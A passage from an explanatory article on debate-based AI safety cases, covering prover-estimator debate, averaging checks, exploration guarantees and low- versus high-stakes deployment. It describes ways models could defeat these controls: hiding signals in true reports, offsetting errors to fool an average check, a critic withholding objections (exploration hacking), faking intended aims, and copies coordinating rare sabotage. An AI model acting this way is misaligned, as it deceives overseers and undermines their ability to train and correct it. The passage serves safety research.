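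This measures the information in the transcript, not its effect on anyone's beliefs. A person would never notice such tiny shifts, though another model reading the transcript might. The result therefore proves that accurate reports can carry a hidden signal, but it doesn't show how strongly a debater could influence a human judge by choosing which true evidence to present.

To fix this, Holland and colleagues let the critic challenge the average error over the last *W* steps as well as the error in a single step. An honest proposer with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that shifts every figure by 1/(150√*W*) or more wins less than 1% of the time. Catching a shift of 1/2,400 requires a window of 256 steps, which takes 256 times as many human answers if the judge samples them for each step as thoroughly as before. The check also detects only errors that mostly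 go in the same direction. A proposer could raise the odd-numbered figures and lower the even-numbered ones to argue for "yes", or do the reverse to argue for "no", and the average error would stay near zero.

Misleading statements can also damage the main conclusion. Buhl and colleagues point out that a proposer might use the same term in different senses in different subclaims, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg". A judge who sees only one leaf can't notice the switch. Cross-examination can expose it, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

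Prover-estimator debate also lacks the counterarguments of the 2018 proposal, in which a debater could answer a misleading point by adding a fact the other side had left out. The estimator can only assign probabilities to the proposer's subclaims. If those subclaims are true but leave out an important fact, the estimator cannot raise it, and the consistency reward would penalize the estimator for doubting the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that future protocols can combine counterarguments with prover-estimator debate's protection against obfuscation.

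### Training that only looks finished

The theorems about equilibrium apply only if training reaches one. When Guan and Hou trained small models, the failure was easy to see because neither model improved much. Buhl and colleagues worry about **exploration hacking**, a failure that could be mistaken for success, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them.

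Suppose the proposer and critic are copies of one model, and the critic recognises a certain kind of bug but never mentions it. Training can't reinforce an objection that the critic never makes, and the proposer isn't penalised for writing such bugs. Both models' rewards level off as they would at an equilibrium, even though the critic could get a much higher reward by pointing the bugs out.

The safety case therefore needs evidence that neither model is passing up large rewards, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees. One idea is to draw many responses from a trusted model and check whether the best would have earned more. Another is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Training the critic further against a frozen proposer may not be enough, because a critic that withholds objections might keep doing so. Buhl and colleagues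 expect a solution to need new methods for examining a model's internal workings, and they call the lack of robust guarantees a major gap in their argument.

A model that reaches the equilibrium in training may still behave differently in deployment, either because the tasks are unfamiliar or because it was only pretending to have the intended aims. Buhl and colleagues would therefore continue the debates during deployment, with debaters arguing about whether each of the agent's actions was the right next step. The company would regularly retrain the model on the results. A version of the model trained as a checker would also debate the finished paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. Repeating the debate helps catch flaws that the judges miss by chance, but not flaws they would miss every time.

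### Rare errors and a single catastrophe

An error rate that is acceptable when sabotage takes many bad actions can be disastrous when it takes only one. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions in each twelve-hour run, and 1% of its actions are bad, independently of each other. If sabotage takes ten bad actions, about one run in 25,000 will contain enough of them. If it takes one, 87% of runs will.

Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to low-stakes settings, where no small number of decisions can do much damage before the next retraining. They assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and try to show that the agent can't make enough of them in one run. But bad actions may not be independent. An average error rate of 1% is consistent with an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes only bad actions in the hundredth. The resets are meant to stop the agent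 from spreading a plan over several runs, but copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims both fail. Retraining after a mistake doesn't help if the first mistake is the catastrophe, and a low error rate doesn't rule out that mistake. A guarantee for each question, like the one Li and colleagues prove, avoids averaging over questions but still depends on the judge being right about the leaves. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the debaters examine possible actions before the agent carries one out. They also hope that methods for finding situations in which a model misbehaves could make training more like deployment. They are far from confident that either idea will work.

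*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify a system that is already built.

Buhl and colleagues say one way to get from low-stakes settings to high-stakes ones is to have the restricted agent do the research needed to make later, more dangerous systems safe. Debate would then have to support conclusions drawn from many of the agent's papers together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that people could combine even correct research into an overconfident safety assessment. A shorter version of the paper argues that debate may not work for such research because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence, such as papers that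 all rely on the same benchmark.
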